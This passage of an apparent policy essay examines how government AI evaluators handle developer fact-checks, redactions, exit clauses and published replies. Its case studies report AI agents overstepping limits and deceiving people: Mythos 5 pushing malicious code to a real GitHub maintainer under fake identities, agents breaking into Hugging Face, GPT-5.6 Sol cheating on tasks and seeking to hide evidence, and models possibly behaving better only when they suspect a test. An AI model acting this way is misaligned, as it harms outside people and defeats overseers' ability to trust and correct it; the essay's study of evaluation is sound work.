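Developers don't always want low scores, either. Skill at hacking or research worries regulators but attracts customers, and OpenAI's playbook calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure". OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. It is too harsh, at least for some companies, to assume that developers never report errors that understate a risk. That assumption is probably closest to the truth for tests of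 safeguards, because a company gains little from a public finding that its protections are weaker than the evaluator thought.

### Four possible remedies

An agreement could require the developer to report every error it finds, whether it is an overstatement or an understatement. Even partial compliance would help. In the illustration, if the duty led developers to get 40 percent of understatements corrected, the lean would halve to about 1.6 points and the typical error would fall to about 6.3. The duty would be hard to enforce because the evaluator would have to show that the developer had noticed a mistake and kept quiet. A named engineer could sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the errors it knows of. The evaluator could also plant a few errors of both kinds in the material it sends for checking and see which ones the developer reports. That would measure the bias directly,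 but it would annoy the company, and the evaluator would have to make certain that it removed the planted errors before publication.

A public log of changes would work better as a check on the evaluator. For each change made after review, it would list the old and new text, who asked for the change, and why. If the report on Tern went from 31 completed tasks to 27, readers could see that Northlight had asked for a recount. Over time, the log would also show whether corrections mostly go in one direction. If errors were equally likely in each direction, ten corrections in a row would make models look safer by chance about once in a thousand times. But a lopsided log could have an innocent explanation, since the underlying errors may be lopsided too, as CAISI's were. The log would also omit any errors that the developer noticed but never reported.

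Keeping such a log seems practical. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the changes to its set of tasks, with 73 added, 15 removed and 53 updated, although METR made these revisions on its own and not at a developer's request. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) went further by publishing company reports that show where a company disclosed something useful that the researchers judged insufficient for a point. State evaluators have disclosed less about how they work with developers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 AI evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described various parts of the process. The two joint British and American reports from 2024 got 1 for review and communication, which includes how to get errors corrected, and 0 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid.

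Fixing methods in writing before testing makes it harder for anyone to choose a method because they like the result. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so METR had a default figure of 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol before anyone could argue for 71 or 270. AISI's preregistration gives some of the same protection, but it leaves out the final prompts, the final setup and the adjustable settings because staff have to tune these once they have the model. These are the choices on which a developer has the most expertise and perhaps the most influence. The evaluator could narrow this gap by recording each choice at the time, along with any advice from the developer, and making no further changes once the scored tests begin.

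Fixed methods can also preserve mistakes. METR's penalty term was part of its regular method, so following that method repeated the error in each new result. An evaluator therefore needs to set its methods in advance but have a way to depart from them, and to log each departure so that readers know about it.

The remaining option is a second evaluator with no tie to the developer. In the illustration, averaging the scores of two evaluators whose errors are independent would cut the typical error from 10 points to 10/√2, or about 7.1, without biasing the score in either direction. One-sided review gives a slightly larger error of 7.7. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, says that repeating a test often exposes mistakes in how the original testers ran it, hidden biases in scoring, and results that depend on small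 changes in wording or temperature. The Forum adds that a repeat is expensive, and that the second team may struggle to get a near-identical model and full records of the original procedure.

Independence is easiest to achieve when a model's weights are public, as with the Chinese model Kimi K3, whose cyber abilities AISI and CAISI jointly assessed in July 2026. To test a closed model before release, the second evaluator also needs the developer's permission, which gives it a tie to the developer. Two government institutes may also make the same mistakes if they share methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes joint work with AISI on ways to review transcripts, which should improve both institutes' checks but could lead both to miss the same problems. If the correlation between two evaluators' errors were 0.5, averaging their scores would reduce the typical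 error only to about 8.7 points.

The second evaluator could instead regrade the saved transcripts without running the model again. This would cost less, require no access to Tern, and probably take only days. The evaluator could find both the four tasks that the grader wrongly passed and the six that failed because of a faulty tool, and would have no reason to mention only the four. It would be less likely to notice weak elicitation, since transcripts show only what the model did, not what it might have done with a better harness. To detect that, the evaluator would still need advice from Northlight's engineers or a new round of tests.

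## Redactions and the power to block a report

A redaction or consent right lets a developer remove true information from a report, which an accuracy check does not. Governments have said little about whether labs hold such rights over government reports, but METR, a nonprofit that tests the same labs' models, has published many of its own terms. METR also partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. Its terms are a useful guide to what a lab will accept, though a lab may want more control over a government's report.

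### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside their companies would start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May, after a procedure with four steps:

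1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose, and could have others removed or anonymised.
3. METR wrote one public report covering all four companies.
4. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft.

METR sent the draft as a courtesy and did not ask for approval, though it made small corrections and added some information in response to comments. Until a company approved the release of any non-public facts, it could also make a *silent exit*, leaving without the public hearing about it.

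This procedure separates the facts a company supplies from the conclusions the evaluator draws. If Northlight had agreed to it, it could have stopped the evaluator from describing Tern's safety filter. But once Northlight read "got past" in the public draft, it could only have asked the evaluator to use a different verb.

A state evaluator could easily adopt the private reports, since AISI already gives developers its results before a launch. The evaluator could also send a courtesy draft, which requires no legal power. A week is much shorter than the 30 days in NIST's standard contract, but it should be enough if the developer's engineers have already checked the settings and disputed transcripts.

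Company approval of non-public facts needs more care, because the evaluator's own results are non-public until the report comes out. If the approval right covered those results, Northlight could remove the main finding, that its product Tern scored 31 out of 50, and leave the rest of the report intact. A state evaluator could avoid this by limiting the right to confidential material that the company supplied, as NIST's 30-day review does.

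### When the company approves the whole text

METR calls the lack of an approval right over the May report "a meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. But in June, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

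OpenAI approved that post even though it reported so much cheating that METR considered none of its measurements robust. Companies with a consent right evidently don't block every unwelcome result. But one example doesn't show how often they block such results, because the public would never see a post that a company refused to approve.

Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, has listed what METR redacted from its earlier evaluation of GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato says the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He considers such a review reasonable for a public output that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

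By that reasoning, a state evaluator should be more reluctant than METR to accept a consent right, because its reports carry official authority. AISI could grant one, since its agreements are voluntary, and the five-year confidentiality clause in NIST's food-safety contract comes close to such a right. But AISI would gain little from granting one, because a redaction right can protect the same secrets without letting the developer block the whole report.

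### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

Redactions mattered a great deal for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026. The report examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

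Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR reports that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help rival developers move faster. A table in the report lists what METR could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

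Anthropic's reason is credible. A rival could learn which lines of research are worth pursuing from an estimate of how much Anthropic's algorithms have improved. If AI development is already moving too fast to be safe, publishing such hints could speed it up further. But the public needs the same evidence to judge how fast AI development is moving. An evaluator that finds a jailbreak can publish how often it worked and withhold the method, whereas at Anthropic some of the measurements were themselves the secret information.

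The main measure left in the public version is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, METR estimates that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A sceptical reader with only these figures could reasonably conclude that progress had barely accelerated. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

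In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes the published figures to be only the part of its case that METR was allowed to make, and infers that its full case is stronger. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. The hidden evidence may be less decisive than he expects, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

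A conclusion without its evidence is also less useful in a young field. In September, before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because agreed rules exist for adding them up, but outsiders need to see the measurements when experts still disagree about which ones matter.

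Anthropic did allow some awkward material to be published. In August, its public report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

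The redaction terms for that review were equally wide, so Anthropic could presumably have removed the figures from its private report. It also had a commercial motive to avoid embarrassment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Anthropic seems to have used its very wide power here mostly for the purpose it gave. A state evaluator could accept the same terms, but it would be relying on every developer to show similar restraint.

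### Telling readers whether the missing parts matter

A *materiality statement* tells readers whether a report's conclusions depend on anything that was redacted. METR has written several kinds, and the one in the Frontier Risk Report is a single sentence saying that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removed information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Companies also removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not mark where these had been.

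The table in the November assessment tells readers more, because it describes the kinds of evidence that are missing. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without giving away the information it had agreed to protect. In a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and judged the redactions by four criteria. These included their scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic had given in public. This is the most demanding kind of statement for a developer, since a weak excuse may attract public criticism. For Tern, it might read:

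> Northlight required us to remove two passages. One described its filter and does not affect our conclusions. The other gave the number of attempts our testers made, which does affect our conclusions, and we disagree with Northlight's reason for removing it.

A state evaluator could describe the material removed from a report with little extra work. In rare cases the description itself might help an attacker, but the evaluator could still say that something important was missing. It should also say whether the developer or the government asked for the removal. Otherwise readers would not know whom to question, and each side could let the other take the blame.

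A materiality statement is less useful when the evidence was never in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an Anthropic report from February 2026, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. An evaluator could likewise omit a passage because it expects the developer to redact it. To guard against this, a state evaluator could list all the main evidence it relied on, including evidence it had not tried to publish.

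### The terms for embedded evaluators

Some labs now host evaluators inside the company and give them access similar to that of employees. These *embedded* evaluators see far more confidential material than outside testers, so the wording of a redaction right matters more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, describes the terms of several such engagements.

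One was an investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms, so it could have removed most of what the evaluators learned. The evaluators did publish a detailed account and explained how significant the redactions were.

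Showing OpenAI early versions of that report seems to have improved it. The evaluators had planned to spend two days on site but spent six, after OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions. A state evaluator could ask for the same, and could also insist that its description of the scope and terms not be redacted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed narrower grounds for redaction. Charnock and colleagues report that, under his proposal, a developer could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access on terms that allow it narrow redactions but no veto. Anthropic's *An update on independent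 evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The November assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced these terms, but their narrower grounds for redaction might not have kept much of the missing evidence in the report. Estimates of algorithmic progress are commercially sensitive by almost any definition. The term could also cover an embarrassing test result, since a bad score hurts sales. A state evaluator that adopted Amodei's list would need to limit "commercially sensitive" to information that would help a competitor build or improve a product, and exclude information that would only damage the developer's reputation.

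In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication and periods of responsible disclosure. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. As written, this is narrower than its right in the Hugging Face investigation, but companies treat much of what they have not published as confidential, so the difference could be small in practice. Anthropic's terms for METR give the evaluator a better basis for refusing a redaction, because each redaction has to fall within a limited set of categories.

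Two of OpenAI's evaluators have terms that would be especially useful to governments. Apollo Research, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out, before the work is finished, what the group will assess, what it expects to publish and what conditions its staff will work under. Readers can later compare the report with this plan and ask about anything missing.

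A state evaluator could do both. OpenAI has accepted these terms from small private groups, so it would struggle to explain why a government's terms must stay secret. Anthropic has agreed not to veto METR's reports, so it would similarly struggle to justify a veto over a government's. If a company argued that a government's findings do more commercial damage, that would be a better reason for careful fact-checking than for a veto.

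Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says the programme does not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also say the programme falls far short. Restricting access can have much the same effect as a redaction, since evaluators cannot publish what they never see. They may also know too little to write a useful materiality statement. A state evaluator could partly address this by listing the access requests that the developer refused.

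### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four amounts of information that the public might get about an embedded assessment:

- nothing, not even that it took place
- a statement naming the developer and giving the purpose and dates
- a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations
- a detailed report that adds the methods, the supporting evidence and unresolved questions.

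State evaluators have used most of this range. AISI's code-named tests of unreleased models can stay entirely secret, while CAISI has announced how many evaluations it has completed but not what most of them found. AISI's post on Claude Mythos Preview resembles a summary, and the joint British and American reports of 2024 were detailed.

Each level has drawbacks. A bare statement could mislead customers if Northlight advertised Tern as "tested by the government" and they took that to mean it had passed. With a summary, the two sides may disagree over what to include. A developer may want to omit a near miss, arguing that nobody was harmed, even if it exposed an important weakness. A detailed report lets outsiders check the reasoning, but it contains more secrets to argue about and may discourage companies from taking part.

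Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have limited time to point out factual errors and could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to its conclusions.

A state evaluator could write all of these rules into a voluntary agreement without new legislation, subject to any legal duties of confidentiality. Quarterly reports would suit a permanent team inside a lab, but a report after each launch makes more sense for AISI's tests of individual models. The evaluator's editorial control is probably the hardest rule to negotiate and the most valuable. Without it, a developer could ask the evaluator to rewrite a finding so that a legitimate redaction also removed the criticism.

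The paper also suggests that evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body when a serious concern remains unresolved. A state evaluator is part of the government, so it could keep a full version for ministers and redact only the public one. Redactions would then do less harm to policy than they do when METR agrees to them, but customers and outside researchers would be no better off.

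### Whether to let a developer leave

Companies taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without public disclosure, which worked much like a veto. A company could still withdraw after reading METR's private report about it, before deciding which facts to release. METR offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. The public report names four participants, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew.

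Charnock and colleagues describe a milder exit clause, under which the developer can block the findings but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. Either kind of clause makes it less risky for a company to let evaluators in before anyone knows what they will find. The company also learns about its weaknesses and can fix them, even if it blocks the report.

An invented example shows what the public might gain and lose if developers can withdraw silently from an assessment. Suppose three of ten developers have a serious, undiscovered weakness. If developers cannot withdraw, only four agree to be assessed. On average, 1.2 of those four have the weakness, and the public hears about every case. If they can withdraw silently, all ten take part, but two of the three with the weakness withdraw when they see the results.

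| | Developers assessed | Weaknesses found | Weaknesses made public | Share of published reports that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Silent exit | 10 | 3 | 1 | 12.5% |

The silent exit more than doubles the number of weaknesses that developers learn about. But the public hears about slightly fewer, and the eight published reports make the industry look less than half as risky as it is. The result depends on the assumptions. For example, if only one of the three withdrew, the public would hear about two weaknesses, but the share of bad reports would still be too low, at two in nine.

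If the same two companies had to leave openly, readers would see eight reports and two assessments without findings. They could suspect the worst, and in this example they would be right. A company with a mildly bad result might then publish it to avoid suspicion of something worse. But a company that left for an innocent reason, such as a cancelled product, might still look guilty. Some companies would refuse to take part on those terms, so fewer than ten would probably join.

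Bot Mutiny notes that midway through METR's November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. METR told readers that the check had been dropped, so anyone who considers the question important can ask Anthropic about it.

A government evaluator that relies on voluntary cooperation could let developers withdraw openly, but secret withdrawals would be hard to conceal and harder to justify. Legislators can ask which models the evaluator has tested, and American officials keep their legal right to communicate with Congress. The EU AI Office doesn't need to offer either option when it uses its power to demand access. Once each model is on sale, AISI and CAISI could publish a list of the assessments they began and whether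 a report followed.

The deadline for leaving also matters. If Northlight had to decide before the scored tests began, it could back out over a dispute about secrets or staff time, but not because of a bad score. This deadline would remove most of the bias in the example, but also much of the reassurance that persuades nervous companies to join. Charnock and colleagues list an exit clause as an option, but conclude that assessments need guarantees that developers cannot block the findings.

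## Published replies and competing accounts

A developer that cannot block a finding can still publish a reply, which can add facts that nobody outside the company knows. How much the reply adds depends on when it appears and how much evidence the developer had when writing it.

The simplest form of reply is a comment printed in the report itself. US government auditors print comments from the agencies they audit this way. Everyone who reads that testers got past Tern's safeguards within four hours would also see Northlight's answer, but Northlight would have to write it on the evaluator's schedule. Northlight could instead publish a separate statement on the same day, with as much detail as it liked, though people who read only the government's report would miss it. Both forms require some advance notice.

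A later rebuttal gives the developer time to rerun the disputed tests, but customers may have already formed their opinions by then. The most ambitious reply is a parallel study, in which the developer investigates the same events with its own methods. This can take months and requires the evaluator's transcripts, especially if the developer has agreed not to log the tests.

Anthropic used several of these forms in 2026, after one of AISI's cyber tests went wrong.

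### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that the models could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

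UK AISI's *Incident Report* followed on 4 August. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

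AISI pointed out that most of the 17 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better basis for comparison. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI reported no such action in the other five models' 44 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI did not name those five models, so their developers had nothing to respond to and received no credit.

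AISI was also reporting on its own failure. It had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it admitted being too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summed up the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies.

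An evaluator in this position has a reason to focus more on the model's conduct than on its own, so a reply from the developer is a useful check. AISI reduced the need for that check by conceding that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It also said that the faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

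### The first replies

AISI told GitHub about the incident before publishing, and together they removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted. AISI did not say in its post whether Anthropic or OpenAI had seen a draft.

Anthropic responded on the day of publication. It said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely, and that it looked forward to learning more from AISI while it investigated, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The reply was polite but drew attention away from the model and to the testing. OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. That day, OpenAI also disclosed a separate case in which its models had broken into a real website during tests by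 the security company Irregular.

Anthropic responded further on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company noted that Mythos 5 had been running without its usual safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. It also accepted, as eWeek reported, that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some external cyber tests. In less than four weeks, Anthropic had gone from calling for a conversation to accepting part of the blame and announcing changes. A comment printed in AISI's August report could have contained only the earlier, less informative response.

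### Two studies of the same evidence

On 23 October, 80 days after the first report, AISI and Anthropic each published a long analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI's is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked. A few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group used redacted versions. AISI does not mention an exchange of drafts in its description of the arrangement, but each side evidently knew much about the other's results before publication.

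Each organisation calls the other's work independent, which is fair for the conclusions, but both used the same transcripts and similar tools. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their experiments in a version of Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and used Claude Opus 5 both to run the simulated scenarios and to classify what the models did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic also had a Claude model simulate the outputs of software tools, and it could not check all its automated classifications by hand. If Claude models misjudge this kind of behaviour, both studies could be wrong in the same direction. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a third review.

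The two studies agree on most of what happened. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that it was very hard to stop once it had begun. AISI found that the model often gave bad reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was not a real person. All the clearly invalid reasons AISI identified favoured continuing the attack.

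In its study, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never seen such deception of real people in an earlier incident or internal test. But it rated the overreach as somewhat less severe than in a similar case it had disclosed in September, because Mythos 5 had first tried permitted methods and AISI's faulty instructions had made success that way "very difficult, if not impossible". A right of reply exists so that developers can raise mitigating facts like this one about a test, and readers could check Anthropic's claim against AISI's own account.

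Some results seem to conflict. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays. That fell to 13 percent, according to Bot Mutiny, when Anthropic inserted a thought about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning. AISI similarly added up to 16 clarifications to the model's summary of its earlier work, including that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 still kept attacking in every sample. When AISI also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

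The published methods suggest why these results differ. Anthropic made its edit before the attack began, whereas AISI intervened when the model was about to submit the malicious code. When Anthropic restarted the transcript from later points, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if the edited transcript showed that the targets were real. Together, the studies suggest that a warning works far better before the model has committed to a plan. If the two sides had issued only short press statements, their results would have looked contradictory, with one side saying that the model holds back when it considers the harm and the other that it carries on regardless.

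### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
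|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's replays also showed an improvement. Its newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time.

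The two organisations differ over the cause. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says it cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, while the more recent Anthropic models did so much more often. A model would get the same score whether it held back only because it suspected a test or would also hold back outside one.

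Both explanations could be partly true, and Anthropic stated its own cautiously. The difference still matters to anyone deciding whether to let these models work unsupervised, because an improvement that depends on the models suspecting a test might disappear in ordinary use. There is also reason not to treat the problem as solved. In another assessment, eWeek reported, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent for an earlier Mythos model.

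Anthropic is better placed than AISI to settle the question. Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic could, for example, run the same scenarios on versions of a model from before and after the relevant training, and compare how often each version identifies them as possible tests. A reply is most useful when it includes evidence the evaluator cannot get. Under an access agreement, the evaluator could request such evidence whenever a developer publicly offers its own explanation of a finding, and the developer could share it in confidence if it reveals training methods.

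### Developers without an agreement

As a partner, Anthropic received the full transcripts and had regular discussions with AISI's researchers, but this did not guarantee favorable results. In separate tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. The partnership also did not guarantee AISI early access, since Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release tests in September.

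The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models' weights, so they cannot offer evaluators access in exchange for a preview of the findings or a chance to reply. They get either one only if the evaluator offers it. In September 2025, CAISI reported that several DeepSeek models were less capable than American ones and much easier to jailbreak. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. In its summary, AISI said the model trails the leading US models in cyber abilities.

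Governments have some good reasons to treat partners and foreign rivals differently. A partner hands over unreleased models and confidential details of its safeguards, so it needs to check that the report doesn't disclose either. A government may also be unwilling to send a foreign company its best methods of attack. An embargo would also achieve less, because a developer cannot patch copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

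The case for checking facts still holds. An evaluator is probably more likely to make mistakes about a Chinese model, because its engineers have not advised on the harness or the settings. Moonshot might also object if an evaluator compared its Kimi model, run without filters, with an American product running behind its developer's filters. That comparison would be accurate for someone who downloads Kimi and runs it without filters, but misleading for someone who uses it through a service with its own filters.

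The evaluator also faces different pressures. It may worry about losing access if it is too harsh on a domestic partner, whereas its own government may welcome a harsh result for a foreign rival. One of the stated purposes of CAISI's agreements with American labs is to understand how countries compare. An error that made a Chinese model look worse could therefore be published because no one in the process had much reason to look for it.

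Public weights let Moonshot, or any university with enough computing power, repeat the test and publish a competing account without anyone's permission. Anthropic's models lack this safeguard. Repeating the test works only if the evaluator publishes its settings and enough of its tasks. If the evaluator used private test questions, outsiders can check the general conclusion with other questions but not the score itself.

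A state evaluator could let a foreign developer review and answer a finding without granting it redaction rights or an embargo. It might send Moonshot the settings and the transcripts of disputed tasks, with dangerous details removed, allow a week for corrections, and publish the company's reply. This would take the evaluator little effort and make the finding harder to dismiss as propaganda, especially in countries that are choosing between American and Chinese models.

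### How often companies respond in public

Anthropic's long public response to the AISI incident may be unusual. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what companies do after outsiders report a problem. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

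Of these, the researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86 percent, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

A company counts as having responded only if it described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 86 percent would include a company that fixed the flaw but never said so, and one that announced a fix without mentioning who had found the problem. A rebuttal isn't a mitigation, so even a company that showed a finding was wrong would seem to count as not having responded.

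Companies probably often fix flaws privately when state evaluators find them, since these evaluators usually give developers their results before launch. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 cases, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 percent, and the study's headline figure would be the same. That figure measures how often the public can see that a company has acted on a finding, which is what a customer or a legislator needs to know, but it is a poor guide to how many flaws remain. It also combines findings from state evaluators, universities and private groups, so the rate for government findings alone could be higher or lower.

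Governments' own responses were also limited. The study documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. These counts exclude findings about unnamed models, because nobody can check whether a company has fixed a flaw without knowing whose model had it.

### A right to reply and a duty to reply

Belfer Center researchers found more formal oversight arrangements in food, medicine, energy, transport and finance, and they suggest that AI could borrow mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up. A state evaluator could start by requiring a developer that sees a serious finding before publication to answer it in print. The developer already gets time to prepare and a chance to correct errors, so it's reasonable to ask for a published reply in return.

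The duty need not require the company to agree. It could dispute the finding, describe a fix, or say that it plans to do nothing and why. If it missed the deadline, the evaluator would print that it had not responded. For Tern, the exchange might read:

> Northlight accepts this finding and changed its filter on 3 May. We repeated the test on 10 May, and the method no longer worked.

The second sentence matters most because it comes from the evaluator. Without a retest, readers would have only Northlight's word that it had solved the problem, and a duty to reply might just lead to more press statements that reassure readers.

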